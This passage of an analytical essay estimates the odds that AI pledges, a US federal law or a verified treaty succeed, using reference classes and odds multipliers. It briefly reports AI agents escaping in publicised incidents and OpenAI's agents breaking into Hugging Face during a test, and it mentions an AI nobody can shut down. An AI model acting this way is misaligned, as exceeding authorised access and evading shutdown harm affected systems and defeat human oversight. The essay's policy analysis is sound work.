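Very few companies train the most capable models. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. A regulator with five firms to watch could inspect all of them, which no workplace safety agency can do. But according to Stigler's theory, five rich firms can also organise and lobby easily.

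Computing power is also concentrated. According to *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026), the United States and China account for more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, including the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. Governments could use this concentration to detect the largest training runs or deny a country the chips it needs.

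Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such a chokepoint would hold. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. The main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. This is a strong objection to any plan that depends on keeping a capability scarce. It matters less for a law that requires the leading developers to report accidents or submit to audits, which can work even if others catch up.

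Visible incidents help laws pass. American drug laws passed when a disaster revived a bill that was already waiting. The FRONTIER Act is now before Congress, and AI agents have escaped in a series of well-publicised incidents. But fear can produce poor laws. Schlott, in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, quotes the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni, who supports regulation but is "terrified" of what politicians will do with a technology they don't understand. The incidents therefore justify a higher estimate of the chance that a law passes, but not of how well it would work.

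Regulators could also use AI themselves. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers and other regulated firms would have to buy services from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete by building better tools. A private regulator for banks, for instance, could use machine learning to sample transactions continuously.

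The proposal is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the tools work, and Clark co-founded Anthropic. Firms that choose their own regulator may also prefer a lenient one, as the polluting plants in Gujarat apparently did with their auditors. Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the private regulators, but that requires expertise the government was already short of. For now, AI tools don't justify adjusting the estimate.

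### What could make AI harder to govern

AI capabilities are improving much faster than legislatures usually act. Nagar and Eaves cite a METR estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and some later estimates are around four months. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year Congress. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

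Rapid technical change weakens a law most when the law contains details that go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but the bill's threshold would still have excluded an important model.

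The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness because its rules apply to models, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, though this would somewhat reduce democratic control. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure small companies.

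Rivalry between states matters most for the treaty. Koonin argues that no country can limit AI capabilities alone, because the knowledge is public and computing power is for sale. Koonin also names verification and national self-interest as hard constraints on any regime. The United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidents, which helps explain their incident channel. But a limit on capabilities would require each to give up a possible military advantage while trusting that it could catch the other cheating.

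Governments also depend on the firms they would regulate. Private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, which makes it hard to hire people who understand the technology. The firms also help write the rules. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately given lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reports and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

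The US government can act quickly on AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that such deals are less transparent and less stable than laws.

A different worry is that a government could abuse its emergency powers. Winter and Bullock think the government appears to have done this in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They add that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency.

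### The estimates after adjustment

Nobody has measured how much more common these features are among successes than among failures, so the multipliers in the table are judgements. They cover only the features that seem most important for each outcome.

| Outcome | Raises the odds | Lowers the odds | Combined | Range tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most signatories meet a pledge | fear of new laws after visible incidents, × 3/2 | competition between firms, × 2/3 | 1 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
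| Congress adopts a law | visible incidents, × 2 | lobbying and a possible veto, × 3/4 | 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| The law changes conduct | few developers to watch, × 3/2 | changing products and dependence on the firms, × 2/3 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| A treaty sets verified limits | concentrated computing power, × 3/2 | rivalry between states, × 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 |

A 48% chance that a law is adopted equals odds of about 0.92 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 1.38 to 1, or a 58% chance. The chance that a law is adopted and changes conduct is then 58% × 47%, or about 27%.

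| Target | Starting estimate | With other weights | After adjustment | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge that most signatories meet | 35% | 33–36% | 35% | 27–46% |
| Federal law that changes conduct | 23% | 10–36% | 27% | 6–51% |
| Treaty with verified limits | 17% | 14–22% | 9% | 4–22% |

The full range runs from the least favourable weights with the lowest multiplier to the most favourable weights with the highest. It doesn't cover every source of error, because the rates themselves come from small samples. For the law, the range is so wide that the same records could support calling success unlikely or calling it an even bet. A verified treaty looks unlikely across the whole range, although the 30% for treaties like the Montreal Protocol was a guess.

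The pledge has the highest estimate mainly because its target is the easiest to meet. The pledge only has to be complied with, so the 35% includes pledges that ask for nothing new, whereas the law has to change what developers do. Because the two estimates measure success at different stages, the table doesn't show that governments should prefer pledges to laws.

### Whether AI has a reference class at all

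One could object that AI is too unusual to estimate from the record of past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), from their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, they write, but human extinction caused by AI resembles nothing in the past. Without a reference class or a reliable theory, a forecaster can only guess. In one long forecasting tournament, AI experts' high-end estimates were at least 100 times experienced forecasters' low-end estimates.

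But they are writing about extinction, and they describe uniqueness as a matter of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had done that, but a Greek exit still belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. The three targets here also belong to broader classes. AI may be new, but legislatures have often passed laws to control powerful industries, and companies have often made promises under pressure.

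Governance forecasts are also easier to check than forecasts of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this one is worse. A good record on everyday events is therefore weak evidence of skill with tiny risks. But a 35% forecast for a pledge is well above 1%, and the deadline will usually arrive within a few years, so anyone who made 50 such forecasts could find out whether their numbers were roughly right.

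The objection still applies to the adjustments, which rest on judgement, and to the treaty estimate, which rests on five weapons and a guess. But the people who raise it also use reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because electricity and computers did. *AI is not normal technology* criticises this inference, arguing that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies. Neither side can avoid comparing AI with something, so it is better to name the comparison and show how much it affects the estimate.

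### Governing before or after deployment

If a useful federal law is far from certain, it matters how much can safely wait for one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. On this view, institutions will have time to adapt. They would rely mainly on resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, because they think AI's risks are hard to identify before people use it.

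They don't apply the argument about slow adoption to deliberate misuse, since an attacker needn't wait for companies to reorganise. They point instead to past success in adapting. For years, tools that find software flaws far faster than people can have been freely available, and defenders made good use of them. For biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

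A law has to pass every stage of the four-stage chain of governance, but resilience relies on separate defences, so some can work even if others fail. If five independent measures each had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This overstates the protection, because better security at hospitals doesn't protect the power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the American government's record on resilience is underwhelming, since resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and Congress to fund it.

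Slow adoption by ordinary businesses gives no protection against a model that causes harm before its release. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Such incidents expose a weaker point in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the pace of research is less important because AI's risks arise mainly from deployment.

Winter and Bullock would prepare governments without yet deciding what to restrict. They call this radical optionality. For now, they would avoid heavy regulation and spend almost without limit on the state's ability to regulate later. Their proposals include:

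- mandatory reports from developers to a government office;
- protection for employees who disclose serious risks;
- government testing of models;
- better pay and faster hiring for technical staff.

They argue that if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost. Some governments are already building capacity to govern AI. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute (LawAI, 2026), and Britain gives its institute roughly ten times the funding of the American one.

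Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a government with more capacity might regulate too much or abuse its power, so they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. Another weakness of their plan is that an option to regulate later is valuable only if the government can still use it. While officials prepare, companies and customers build more around existing systems, and the American chemicals law shows how easily those systems can become exempt. Expert staff can't remove that obstacle if the legislature won't act.

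The two camps mostly agree on immediate steps. Both want more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. These measures are also the most likely to be worth taking whichever of the estimates above is right, because they cost little and would help a later law succeed.

Supporters of precaution reply that some harms can't be repaired, so learning from them comes too late. Late regulation has generally relied on mistakes that society survived. Congress could still change the law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. A pathogen that spreads worldwide, or an AI system that nobody can shut down, might leave no chance to try again.

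Experts can also be badly wrong about a first trial. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, cites the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

Winter and Bullock object that strict rules may push development to countries with less oversight, and that precaution gives little guidance on what to regulate when nobody understands the risk. They also point out that advanced AI might prevent other catastrophes. Drug regulation offers a partial answer to the second objection. Because the law put the burden of proof on the company, Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide before she knew it caused birth defects. A similar rule for AI could require developers to show that a model stays within its authorised limits before they release it. To prevent another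 Hugging Face attack, the rule would also have to cover internal tests.

Such a rule would probably delay useful products, as drug approval has, so the case for it is strongest where the possible harm is both severe and irreversible. For those dangers, the 27% estimate suggests that a country relying on a later federal law would fail to get an effective one about three times in four.
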